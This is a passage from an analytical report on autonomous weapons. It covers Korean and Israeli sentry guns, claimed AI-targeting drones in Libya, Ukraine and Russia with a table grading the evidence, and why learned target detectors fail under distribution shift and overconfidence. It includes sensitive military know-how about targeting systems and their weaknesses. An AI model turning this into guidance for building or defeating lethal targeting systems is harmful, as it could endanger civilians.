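### The Super aEgis II and its three modes

DODAAM, another South Korean company, did design a sentry gun to fire by itself, the Super aEgis II, which it showed at a robotics fair in 2010. The standard version has a 12.7 mm gun, much heavier than the SGR-A1's 5.56 mm weapon. DODAAM claims that the gun's sensors can detect a person at 3 kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres at night. In the original design, as Boulanin and Verbruggen describe it, the gun would detect people, question and warn them through a speech interface, and shoot, all without an operator.

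Prospective buyers worried that DODAAM's gun would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company gave it three modes, with a human in, on or out of the loop. When a human is in the loop, an operator must enter a password to unlock the firing mechanism and then give the command to shoot. DODAAM said all its customers had chosen to keep a human in the loop.

This is the manufacturer's statement about how its customers use their guns, and Boulanin and Verbruggen take it from a single press report of July 2015. Even if it was accurate then, a customer could presumably switch modes later without changing the hardware, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice. The Super aEgis II can operate as an autonomous weapon, but its owners reportedly use it like a remote-controlled one.

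The buyers could have had automatic fire from the start, and their request suggests they were more worried about shooting the wrong person than about responding too slowly. Many of them probably had guards nearby who could deal with an intruder. Boulanin and Verbruggen name Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as customers. These countries reportedly use the gun to protect air bases and some critical infrastructure.

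It is less clear whether South Korea has ever used the gun. Neither New Atlas nor Army Technology could confirm that it was at the border. According to *DMZ Tech & Robots*, DODAAM's vice-president, Park Sung-ho, thought it could be useful along the DMZ despite the armistice. Boulanin and Verbruggen also mention an allegation that the South Korean army used a vehicle-mounted version, the Athena, in combat in Iraq. One of their two sources dates from 2005, five years before DODAAM finished the Super aEgis II, so it may well concern a different robot.

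### Israel's guns on the Gaza border

Boulanin and Verbruggen identified only one other sentry gun, Sentry Tech, from the Israeli company Rafael. Its developers finished it in 2007, and Israeli forces have used it along the border with Gaza. When the system detects a person, it alerts an operator, who takes control, can issue a warning over the audio link, and decides whether to fire. Israeli operators have reportedly killed people with it, although Boulanin and Verbruggen record only that the army used it at the border. If those reports are right, it has the deadliest known record of any sentry gun.

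A human operator may still shoot someone who is not a lawful target. The operator may see only a distant figure on a screen, and may have orders to shoot anyone who comes within a certain distance of the fence. An operator who follows such an order applies much the same rule as an automatic gun that fires at every human shape. On the Gaza border, where people live and farm nearby, this rule would lead to more wrongful killings than in an empty strip of land.

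### Is everyone in the zone an enemy?

According to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to identify any person in the DMZ as an enemy. The gun therefore did not have to determine whether someone was a soldier, which its heat and motion sensors could not do. Velez-Green defends the rule, arguing that the zone is too heavily fortified for civilians to be there and that most North Korean refugees travel through China, Laos and Thailand. He accepts that the rule would do more harm than good on the border between the United States and Mexico, where hardly anyone who crosses is a military threat.

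Boulanin and Verbruggen report a similar legal argument. Some lawyers hold that automatic fire could be lawful in a place like the DMZ if it is reasonable to assume that no civilians are present and the circumstances make the force proportionate. Others hold that a gun that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers or judge proportionality may never lawfully fire by itself.

Not everyone in the DMZ is an attacker. A South Korean farming village, Daeseong-dong, lies inside it, and some defectors cross it on foot. In November 2017 a North Korean soldier ran across the border at Panmunjom, where the two sides meet inside the DMZ, while his comrades shot at him. A camera would have shown a man in enemy uniform running south. People sometimes cross in the other direction too. StrategyPage reported in 2010 that a South Korean criminal had crossed the DMZ the year before and sought asylum in the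 North to avoid arrest. A gun that responds to any human shape would have classed all these people as intruders, even though none of them would have been attacking South Korea.

South Korean soldiers would also look like intruders. The designers evidently expected friendly soldiers to approach the gun, since an access code would be pointless if everyone in view were hostile. The gun has a range of 800 metres, but if it checks the code at ten metres, it has to hold its fire while people come that close. A soldier who is badly wounded or has forgotten the code would fail the check.

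DODAAM was reportedly working on an update that would let the Super aEgis II tell friend from foe by the features of a person's uniform. That could protect a South Korean patrol, but it could also identify a defecting North Korean soldier as a foe. An infiltrator could defeat it by wearing a South Korean uniform.

How often the presumption is right depends largely on whether there is a war. During an invasion, nearly everyone coming south through the zone would be an attacker. In peacetime, which is likely to be most of a sentry gun's service life, very few people cross. According to StrategyPage's 2010 article, the last two incursions were four years earlier, and the North Korean soldiers retreated when South Korean troops fired. With so few attackers, even a handful of defectors could make up a large share of the people a gun encounters.

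Velez-Green favours guns that can fire by themselves under supervision because he expects them to deter a North Korean attack. He argues that an operator could switch off a gun that shot the wrong people and prevent further deaths, but concedes that this might not save the first people it shot at. A defector often comes alone, so the operator may react too late to save anyone.

### The border in 2026

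South Korea still wants to save manpower on its border, as it did with the SGR-A1. In 2006 a defence ministry official said the project's goal was to hand soldiers' guard and observation duties to a robot system, whereas Samsung's spokesman said in 2010 that the robots would work alongside soldiers. South Korea now plans to cut troops at its border outposts from about 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040, with AI surveillance taking over much of the watching. Spread evenly over 250 kilometres, that would be a drop from 88 soldiers per kilometre to 24.

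Surveillance equipment for the border already uses machine learning. Aju News' *S. Korea's military to test two new surveillance systems in border areas* described equipment, due for testing in 2021, that alerts a control room when people approach the fence. If someone approaches stealthily, the system works out the direction from the pattern of sound and monitors the area with a linked camera. Its algorithms learn from data collected in the field, which should improve detection over time. The 2025 CCW draft would restrict such learning in a weapon. It is less dangerous in a fence sensor, because a false alarm mostly wastes a soldier's time, although a missed intruder could be more serious.

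The army may soon add mobile robots. Shin (2026), in *South Korea Exploring Using Hyundai Robots as Army Numbers Fall*, reported for Bloomberg that the defence ministry was considering machines from the carmaker Hyundai for non-combat roles on the front lines, such as surveillance, reconnaissance and logistics. The candidates included Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics; MobED, a small mobility platform; and the X-ble Shoulder, a wearable frame that supports the arms. In October 2026 the army chief proposed using robots in the DMZ itself.

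The surveillance systems and the roles proposed for the Hyundai machines do not involve weapons. It is unclear whether the robots in the army chief's proposal would be armed. The objection under the armistice that Boulanin and Verbruggen raise about the sentry guns would also apply to armed robots inside the zone.

The planned troop cuts would make it harder to keep a person in control of each gun if South Korea armed the border this way. Suppose it placed 250 guns, one per kilometre, and gave each an operator and a commander, the minimum crew reported for the SGR-A1. Three eight-hour shifts would require 1,500 people, a quarter of the remaining 6,000 troops, before allowing for leave or illness. The army could use fewer people by giving each crew several guns, but Velez-Green notes that people have difficulty controlling several systems at once. Commanders would then have a practical reason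 to let the guns fire by themselves, with crews able only to stop them.

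## Where have weapons chosen their own targets in war?

Armies at war have a stronger motive than border guards to let weapons fire by themselves, because jamming cuts drones off from their pilots and the pilots have become prime targets (Kramer, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, New York Times, 2026). Claims that a weapon with learned targeting has chosen its own target in combat come mainly from Libya and from both sides of the war in Ukraine. There is plenty of evidence that drones track targets after a pilot has marked them, and some evidence that a few have searched for equipment or fuel tanks and attacked without anyone's approval. The evidence that drones have hunted people without approval is much weaker and rests mainly on one passage in a UN report and one drone developer's account.

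### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, forces loyal to Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish military support, routed the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar's troops near Tripoli. A year later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya described the rout in a report that mentioned the Kargu-2, a loitering munition made by the Turkish state-owned company STM.

The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the panel's two-sentence passage. The panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal ...", giving the Kargu-2 as an example of the latter, and by "other loitering munitions". It said the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

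The word "or" leaves open the possibility that remotely piloted aircraft carried out every strike, and "remotely engaged" describes a pilot's work better than an autonomous weapon's. The second sentence is stronger evidence because it describes how the weapons were set up. But the panel did not explain in the passage how it knew this, and examining a wreck would be unlikely to reveal it unless someone had read the software.

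Even the second sentence could describe a weapon that doesn't search for its own targets. A drone that keeps flying at a marked truck after losing its link also needs no data connection. "Find" suggests that the weapon looks for a target itself, but KPBS (2021), an American public broadcaster, said the phrase refers to a weapon that can guide itself once fired, which would include terminal guidance.

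According to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*, STM said that its Kargu drone uses machine learning to classify objects and to select and engage targets, and that 20 of the drones can work together. KPBS noted that operators can also fly the Kargu-2 manually. STM's account of the drone's capabilities does not establish which mode the crews in Libya used.

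The panel did not say whether anyone died, as Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) pointed out. The Lieber Institute's legal analysis, *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), also stressed this omission and treated the episode as only a possible use of autonomous weapons.

If the drones did attack by themselves, it is unclear what class of object they were searching for. If they were searching for people, the law would have required them to be able to spare anyone who was surrendering, though retreating soldiers are generally lawful targets. The Libyan case is therefore a credible report that a weapon with learned targeting was present in a war, but only weak evidence that it chose anyone to kill.

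### Ukraine's pilots hand over the last stretch

Terminal guidance spread in Ukraine because pilots kept losing drones just before impact. The Vietnamese article *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* (VTC News) describes an attack near Borysivka, a Russian-held border village. A reconnaissance drone had detected signs of a Russian drone crew moving into abandoned warehouses. Two Ukrainian pilots attacked with ordinary drones and lost both to jamming.

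A third pilot, Lipa, then flew a Bumblebee, a small four-rotor drone. His navigator compared the camera picture with a digital map and confirmed the target, the east side of a warehouse. Lipa flipped a switch and the drone dived by itself. It lost contact with the crew as it neared the ground, but the software kept the target in view and the drone exploded against the outer wall. A second drone filmed the strike. It is not known whether the explosion hurt anyone.

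In this attack, people alone chose the target. The crew wanted to drive out the Russians inside, but the software only had to keep tracking a piece of wall, so it needed no description of a soldier. Viktoria Kovalchuk of Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports military technology, described the same division of work between people and software in International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

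According to the manufacturer's documents, the Bumblebee had made more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, and pilots say the total has since multiplied. Russian specialists examined a damaged Bumblebee captured at the front and wrote two technical reports on it. They noted many limitations of what they took to be a prototype but expected the technology to be effective. Their judgement is more credible than the manufacturer's because they had no commercial interest in the weapon.

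By January 2026 the Russian and Ukrainian armies were both using drones that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack without human control, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026). VTC News reported that drones under full human control were still far more numerous and caused most of the casualties. Ukraine's armed forces first bought drones with AI functions in 2024, when they purchased 10,000, or one in 200 of the about two million drones produced.

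### How much does terminal guidance improve the hit rate?

The best-known figures come from CSIS, and The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises them. Terminal guidance reportedly raises the hit rate of FPV drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera, from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. So units that used to need eight or nine drones per target often need only one or two.

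These numbers roughly agree. At a hit rate of 15 percent, a unit would use an average of six to seven drones per hit, and at 75 percent, about 1.3. Their agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because the same people may have calculated one figure from the other.

CSIS interviewed dozens of soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology, and nobody ran a controlled trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without it. Crews may save their guided drones for clear days and valuable targets. Pilots may also start counting at different points in a flight. If a pilot counts only the flights in which the software locked onto something, the figure leaves out drones that crashed or lost their link on the way.

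A large improvement is still plausible, because jamming often cut the link just before impact. Even if the figures are much too high, the equipment is cheap enough to be worth buying. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, mass-produces a guidance module for $50 to $100. Suppose a drone costs $500 without the module and $600 with it. If 15 percent of the plain drones hit, each hit costs about $3,300. The guided drones match that cost at a hit rate of 18 percent, so the module saves money if it raises the hit rate by more than three percentage points.

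The most widely used system, VGI-9, can reportedly track targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. A hit rate measures how often the drone reaches the object that the pilot marked. If the pilot marks a farmer's van by mistake and the drone destroys it, the attack still counts as a hit. These figures therefore don't measure how reliably a drone would choose its own targets.

Ukraine's Security Service said that in Operation Spiderweb, its large attack on Russian airbases, drones that lost their signal were supposed to follow a planned route with the help of AI and detonate their warheads once they had reached and identified a designated target. People had still decided what to attack, but the software might have to find it without a pilot first marking it on the screen. The service said the operation combined AI with manual control. Its account does not establish that any drone operating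 without a pilot destroyed an aircraft.

### Does the Hornet need approval to attack?

Ukrainian crews launch Hornet drones towards a designated area, where the drones can search for, identify and track targets autonomously, according to weapons experts who spoke to the BBC in May (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes said the system had learned from thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment. He said Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones towards a rough target area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they find them.

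In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a Russian military blogger similarly described Hornets flying along roads at about 200 metres, identifying a target and attacking before anyone had time to react. He could not see whether a person far away had approved the attack.

Other details suggest that people remain involved. According to the same article, a Hornet "flown by the Azov brigade" struck a Russian truck, and the Azov corps credits its "strike UAV pilots" with such attacks. But a unit could truthfully call someone the pilot of an AI-enabled drone whether that person confirms each target or only launches the drone and watches. The Hornet could therefore have a human in the loop on some flights and not on others.

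Targets are harder for a person to approve at long range. One expert interviewed by UNN said that AI has helped select and recognise the target in nearly every long-range strike on Russian supply routes that Ukrainian units have publicised. He said the software takes over when the operator is too far away, or too slow, to control the attack fully. His account supports the claim that the recognition works over long distances, but it doesn't establish how often a drone attacks something that no person has seen.

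CSIS concluded that there were no fully autonomous weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield, and The Decoder repeated this in April 2026. But much of the evidence in The Decoder's summary dates from 2024, including the drone purchases and a robot assault near Kharkiv that December. The conclusion may well have been right for that period, but it is weak evidence about drones that were attacking convoys in spring 2026.

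The reports on the Hornet mostly concern trucks and supply routes. A model that looks for trucks does not have to judge anyone's status from their appearance, but an attack on a moving truck is likely to kill the driver, so describing such a drone as attacking only machines would be misleading. The model would also need to distinguish an army's fuel tanker from one supplying a civilian petrol station, and the two vehicles may be of the same design.

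### "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar

The most serious Ukrainian claim is that autonomous drones have killed people. In June 2026, New Scientist published an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, of a test about two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications near the contested town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. The crew had switched them to what the developers called "Terminator mode". The summary accompanying the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes the drones' task as destroying anything in a given area.

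If that summary is accurate, the people who planned the test assumed that everyone in the area was an enemy, as Samsung's engineers reportedly did for the Demilitarized Zone. The drones then only had to detect people or equipment, not judge whether each person was an enemy. The assumption is risky near a town, because some civilians stay behind when the front reaches their homes, and soldiers there may be wounded or trying to surrender.

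Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test and, according to Small Wars Journal, is unlikely to. Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, has a commercial reason to advertise what his industry can do, and he waited two years to make the claim public. The drones could not have sent back pictures of the people they attacked because the link was cut. Another drone could have filmed the strikes, as one did at Borysivka, but without such footage or testimony from other witnesses, the only evidence for the claim is Kokhanovskyy's word.

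Small Wars Journal also writes that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. That is hard to reconcile with the mass production of guidance modules for this stage. The rule may actually be about choosing targets, or it may not be enforced. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that can select and engage targets without human involvement.

### The Crimea tests

Mykhailo Fedorov later acknowledged other tests, just after losing his job as Ukraine's defence minister. He said that in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine had tested a drone that chose its own targets and had no radio connection to a pilot (Kramer, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, 2026). Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone. This can be consistent with the official position if a few test flights do not count as fielding a weapon.

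Fedorov said that the targets were fuel depots and military equipment and that no civilians died, according to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian version of Kramer's article on the Russian drone. These drones searched for classes of object. A fuel depot is large and stays in one place, so planners can study pictures of it before launch.

Fedorov was in a much better position to know about the tests than most commentators, and his statement was awkward for Ukraine, which at the UN supports a human role in the use of force. But he is also a leading advocate of robotic warfare, and he named this weapon among the technologies he would like to work on if he moved to a private company. His claim that the tests took place is fairly credible, but his claim that they harmed no civilians is less so, because a drone without a link cannot send back information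 about what was near its target, and outsiders can hardly investigate in occupied Crimea.

### Do Ukrainian gun turrets fire by themselves?

Ukraine also mounts machine guns on ground robots, which raises the same question as the Korean sentry guns. In 2025, Ukrainian units told Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research organisation, that they wanted reliable, easily repaired robots more than full autonomy. They also asked for simpler controls for remote gun turrets. The turrets took great skill to operate because the guns jammed, went out of alignment and were hard to calibrate, faults that also limit how much target-finding software can help.

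The units also wanted turrets on their ground robots that could shoot down drones, but this isn't evidence that they already had turrets that fired without approval. Automatic fire is easier to justify against drones, as it is for Phalanx against missiles, but a bullet that misses a low-flying drone can still hit someone on the ground.

In July 2026, Fedorov went further and argued for a future army in which sensors, drones and machine guns on automatic turrets could replace most front-line infantry. The available accounts therefore indicate that operators remotely control the turrets that fire at people, and that there is an ambition to go beyond remote control.

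Ground robots can achieve a great deal while people control them. The Decoder reported that in April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position with only drones and ground robots. He said that ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months. The Russian soldiers at the position surrendered, and somebody probably had to recognize this through a camera. The earlier robot assault near Kharkiv had used manual remote control. A battle without infantry doesn't show that machines chose whom to shoot, because "unmanned" only means that nobody was on board.

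### What captured Russian drones contain

Much of the evidence about Russian autonomous weapons comes from wreckage. Ukraine's military intelligence examined the V2U, a Russian fixed-wing attack drone, and found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run neural networks on live video. The agency concluded that the V2U could fly and select targets autonomously.

The V2U uses the same hardware to navigate, comparing live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia adopted this method because jamming had made satellite navigation unreliable. A drone that navigates this way needs a camera and a capable computer even if it only flies to fixed coordinates. According to Antena 3, some of the V2U tests involved only the last stretch of an attack. The drone probably came in several configurations, so parts from one wreck may be little evidence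 of how another chose its target.

Ukrainian Major General Vladyslav Klochkov made the stronger claim that the MS001, a version of the Shahed long-range attack drone, "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*). One that air-defence units intercepted in Ukraine's Sumy region carried a Jetson Orin computer, a thermal camera, navigation equipment that resists false signals, and radios for coordinating with other drones.

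The drone could use this equipment to search for targets at night, but the thermal camera and computer could also help a remote pilot see, and an operator might use the radios to confirm a target. To learn what the MS001 does, an investigator would need to recover its software and look for a detector, a list of the classes it attacks, and an engagement rule that lets it strike without a command. Klochkov's public description mostly covers the hardware, so it only weakly supports his claim that the drone decides for itself.

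### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

Investigators say they found some of that software in a simpler Russian drone. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a mass-produced drone that resembles a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city 14 kilometres from the front. It crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

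Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Once it was close, it chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, because it had learned to recognise them. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said the drone had been trained in virtual reality, which suggests that its developers used at least some synthetic images.

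Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside the drones. Ukrainian officials said the computer from the Zaporizhzhia attack was unencrypted, so experts could view its terrain images and read code showing what kinds of target it had learned to attack.

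The missing antennas are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Antena 3 notes, a drone without one might be following a programmed route. The article adds that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip, but that is doubtful, because the drone could use one to match its camera's view to terrain images. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable would also have no antenna and send no radio signals, and Zaporizhzhia is close enough to the front for a cable to reach. But an intact drone of that kind would still contain the cable spool, which investigators would almost certainly have noticed.

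The code is much better evidence. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need a detector that recognises propane tanks, and without a communications link nobody could have approved the tank it found. The list of objects a detector can recognise is usually stored as plain text, even though the network's weights are unreadable. Experts with an intact computer could also run the model on footage of petrol stations to see what it marks. If Ukraine gave outside specialists a copy of the code, they could check the central claim without relying on Ukrainian officials.

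Outsiders have so far checked only part of this account. Officials showed reporters two other AI-guided drones that had failed to explode. The reporters photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed that they were Jetson Orins. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The claim about that drone therefore rests on its resemblance to the others and on officials' statements about its computer.

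Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. She said the attack would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) presented this as fact, and the headline of Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) did not attribute the claim to Ukrainian officials. These articles all followed the New York Times report, so they do not strengthen the claim.

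Calling the drone "fully autonomous" also obscures how much people had decided. They chose the petrol station, and the drone was supposed to choose a propane tank there, so it was searching for a class of object within a very small area. According to local air-defence officials, Russia has aimed its test drones at military recruitment centres and at pumps and propane tanks in petrol stations. If the petrol station had no military use, the attack was unlawful before the drone took off, and better recognition would only have made the drone more likely to hit the tanks.

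The three people died because the drone flew into a wall on its way to the station, not because it mistook them for soldiers. A drone following fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall. The deaths are evidence that a weapon built to choose its final target was in use over a city and endangered people nearby, but they are little evidence of how well its detector worked.

Russia has been testing AI-guided Molniya drones since May 2026, according to Ukrainian air-defence experts. A drone without an antenna cannot send back test results, but Antena 3 reports that Russian reconnaissance drones often film strikes and that informants in the city are thought to report the damage. Russia could therefore improve the system from one wave of attacks to the next.

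### American weapons and the war with Iran

American forces used AI-assisted targeting in their war with Iran. Small Wars Journal distinguishes this from the test at Chasiv Yar because, under American operating concepts, software may help detect, identify or rank targets while a person decides whether to attack. That would make the software a decision-support system, like the one Israel uses to list targets. But these concepts describe how American forces are supposed to work, so they can't establish what every crew did during the war.

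The United States is also developing the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed aircraft that will fly alongside piloted fighters. Its developers emphasise "compliance by design", which means building legal and operational limits into the system from the start. Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit autonomous weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Small Wars Journal criticises it for leaving "appropriate" unclear, especially where jamming may cut the communications link.

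Counting American drones would not reveal how many can choose their own targets. Small Wars Journal points out that a software update can greatly expand what a weapon does a week after a unit receives the weapon. An armed force could buy thousands of remotely piloted drones with good cameras and computers, and later add target-detection software and a new engagement rule without changing how the drones look from outside.

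### How strong is the evidence for each claim?

| System | Claimed autonomy | Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Found and attacked convoys and troops without a data link | Two sentences by a UN panel; the manufacturer's description of the product | Low |
| Bumblebee and guidance modules, Ukraine | Hold a target that a pilot has marked | Accounts by pilots and manufacturers; Russian study of a captured drone | High |
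| Operation Spiderweb drones, Ukraine | Could identify a designated target after losing the signal | The Security Service's account of the design | Moderate for the design, low for actual use |
| Hornet, Ukraine, 2026 | Searches an area for military vehicles | Outside analysts; Russian blogger | High for searching, unclear for attacking without approval |
| Ten drones near Chasiv Yar, about 2024 | Searched for and killed soldiers without approval | One developer's account, two years later | Low |
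| Test drone in Crimea, 2026 | Chose fuel depots and military equipment without a radio link | Statement by a former defence minister | Moderate |
| V2U, Russia | Navigates by camera and selects targets | Captured parts; Ukrainian intelligence assessment | High for navigation, low for selecting targets |
| Shahed MS001, Russia | Finds and attacks targets without commands | Captured parts; a Ukrainian general's statement | Low |
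| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Chose a tank at a petrol station that people had selected | No antenna or radio signals; code that Ukrainian experts say they read | Moderate |

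## Why does learned targeting make mistakes?

A detector learns from the images its developers could collect, and wars keep producing scenes that those images don't cover. Four things cause most of its mistakes: conditions that differ from those in the training images (distribution shift), high confidence scores for wrong answers, learning to recognise the surroundings instead of the target, and deception by an enemy. The harm depends heavily on who is nearby. Where there are very few soldiers, even a detector that rarely mistakes a civilian for a soldier will pick out mostly civilians.

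### New terrain, weather and angles

The best-known military example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. According to 2024 Bloomberg figures relayed by the Kyiv Independent, soldiers had an 84 percent success rate at identifying a tank, while Maven's was about 60 percent, or 30 percent in snow. A success rate can mean several things for a detector, so these figures are better evidence of the drop in performance than of its initial level.

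Maven has changed since then. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) describe how American staff gathered more satellite images early in the Ukraine war and pressed contractors to retrain the models overnight, partly on images of the long line of tanks heading for Kyiv. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the software platform built around these models has improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no figure for how accurately the models recognise targets.

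Newer public measurements come from radar, which can make images of the ground at night and in any weather. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken at two simple sites, one of sandstone and one of bare soil. When tested on images it had not trained on, the network named the right type 96.8 percent of the time at those two sites, but 22.8 percent of the time at a factory, a city and a wood. Random guessing would be right 2.5 percent of the time.

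Another of Shaya's experiments varied the radar's downward viewing angle. A network trained on images from only one angle was right 83 to 89 percent of the time when tested at that angle. When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, average accuracy was 57 percent. It fell to 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, because it left fewer images near the angle being tested. A larger collection might have helped, but Shaya did not test one. This is a particular problem for attack drones, because the angle from which they view a vehicle keeps changing as they dive.

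These percentages are not rates of wrongful attack, and the large drops are more informative than the exact scores. Naming one of 40 cars, buses and trucks is harder than telling a tank from a bus, and confusing two models of truck would often be harmless. But each test image contained exactly one vehicle, so the network did not have to find it first. The study is one person's preprint, although each result is an average of three training runs and the code is public.

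Weather is a further problem for ordinary cameras. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a paper on cameras that watch for small drones, compares the available image collections and finds big gaps. Drone-vs-Bird, a collection of 85,904 images, has none taken in bad weather, and a smaller collection has none taken in bad weather or in winter. Synthetic images have improved detection in unfamiliar settings, especially when developers add a few real ones. Military collections have similar gaps. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) notes that KIIT-MiTA, a set of military scenes photographed from drones, leaves out many real-world conditions, and extends the work to thermal and night-time images.

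Thermal cameras work without daylight, but a vehicle's appearance in them changes with its temperature. A truck that has just stopped has a bright bonnet, and the same truck may be nearly invisible at dawn after a cold night. Crews also alter their vehicles during a war by repainting them, covering them in branches and welding on cages against drones. A burnt-out vehicle may still resemble a working one. Developers can photograph some of these changes, but only after they appear.

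Larger, more general models have not reliably solved this problem in tests. Companies and researchers increasingly start from foundation models, networks already trained on a very large and varied collection of data that need only some adjustment for a particular task. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) cites recent tests in which even foundation models built for overhead images handled some kinds of shift better than others. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a foundation model trained on about 180,000 radar images. It was right 16.8 percent of the time at the new sites, six percentage points below the network first trained on photographs. SARATR-X did better than that network in tests by the dataset's creators, so the ranking probably depends on how people train the two models. Neither model did well in either set of tests.

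### High scores for wrong answers

A targeting model can remain confident when it fails in new conditions, and a confidence threshold then lets many of its mistakes through. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an example that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force gave in 2021. An experimental program first searched for a single missile using a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. It then searched for several missiles using data from another sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

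If the scores averaged about 0.9, a threshold of 0.8 would have let most of the answers through, and about three in four of those answers were wrong. Simpson blamed the training data. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell from the test which change caused the errors.

Shaya has since examined one way that incomplete training data causes misidentification. One network's training images showed all 40 vehicle types at a shallow angle of 15 degrees but only 30 of them at a steep angle of 60 degrees. The steep-angle images made the network worse at identifying the other ten types from that angle. It identified 9 percent of them correctly, compared with 22.4 percent for a network trained without any steep-angle images.

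The network appears to have learned to treat the steep angle itself as a sign that an object was one of the 30 types. Everything it had seen from that angle belonged to one of them, so it gave 89.5 percent of the unfamiliar images one of those 30 names. Its accuracy on the 30 types was about 69 percent, so a user who tested only those would have thought it reasonably good at steep angles.

For the same reason, a model trained on images of enemy trucks from every angle but of ambulances only from the side may well label an ambulance as a truck in an image taken from directly above. Shaya describes such errors as confident misidentifications, although the study reports the network's labels but not its confidence scores. The network also had no "unknown" option. The experiment is therefore good evidence that gaps in training data lead to wrong labels, but the Air Force test, though weak evidence,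 is still the better support for the claim that confidence scores stay high when the labels are wrong.

Engineers can reduce this danger without trusting the score. A drone or aircraft can usually measure its viewing angle, so software can compare that angle with those in the training images for each type of vehicle and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. Shaya recommends this rule, which doesn't require a better network. An autonomous weapon has no analyst, so the equivalent rule would be to break off the attack. Its makers would have to accept many missed opportunities, because unfamiliar views are common in war.

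A more general safeguard is a monitor, a second program that compares incoming images with the training images and raises an alarm when they differ too much. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* compares several such tools on whether they detect the shift and how quickly they respond. A surveillance aircraft that circles for hours can use a monitor that needs a few hundred images, but a drone on a one-way flight may hit something before the monitor responds.

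### Recognising the field instead of the tank

Training rewards a network for correct answers, regardless of which part of the image it uses. If most photographs of tanks show muddy roads and most photographs of cars show paved ones, the network can score well by distinguishing mud from pavement.

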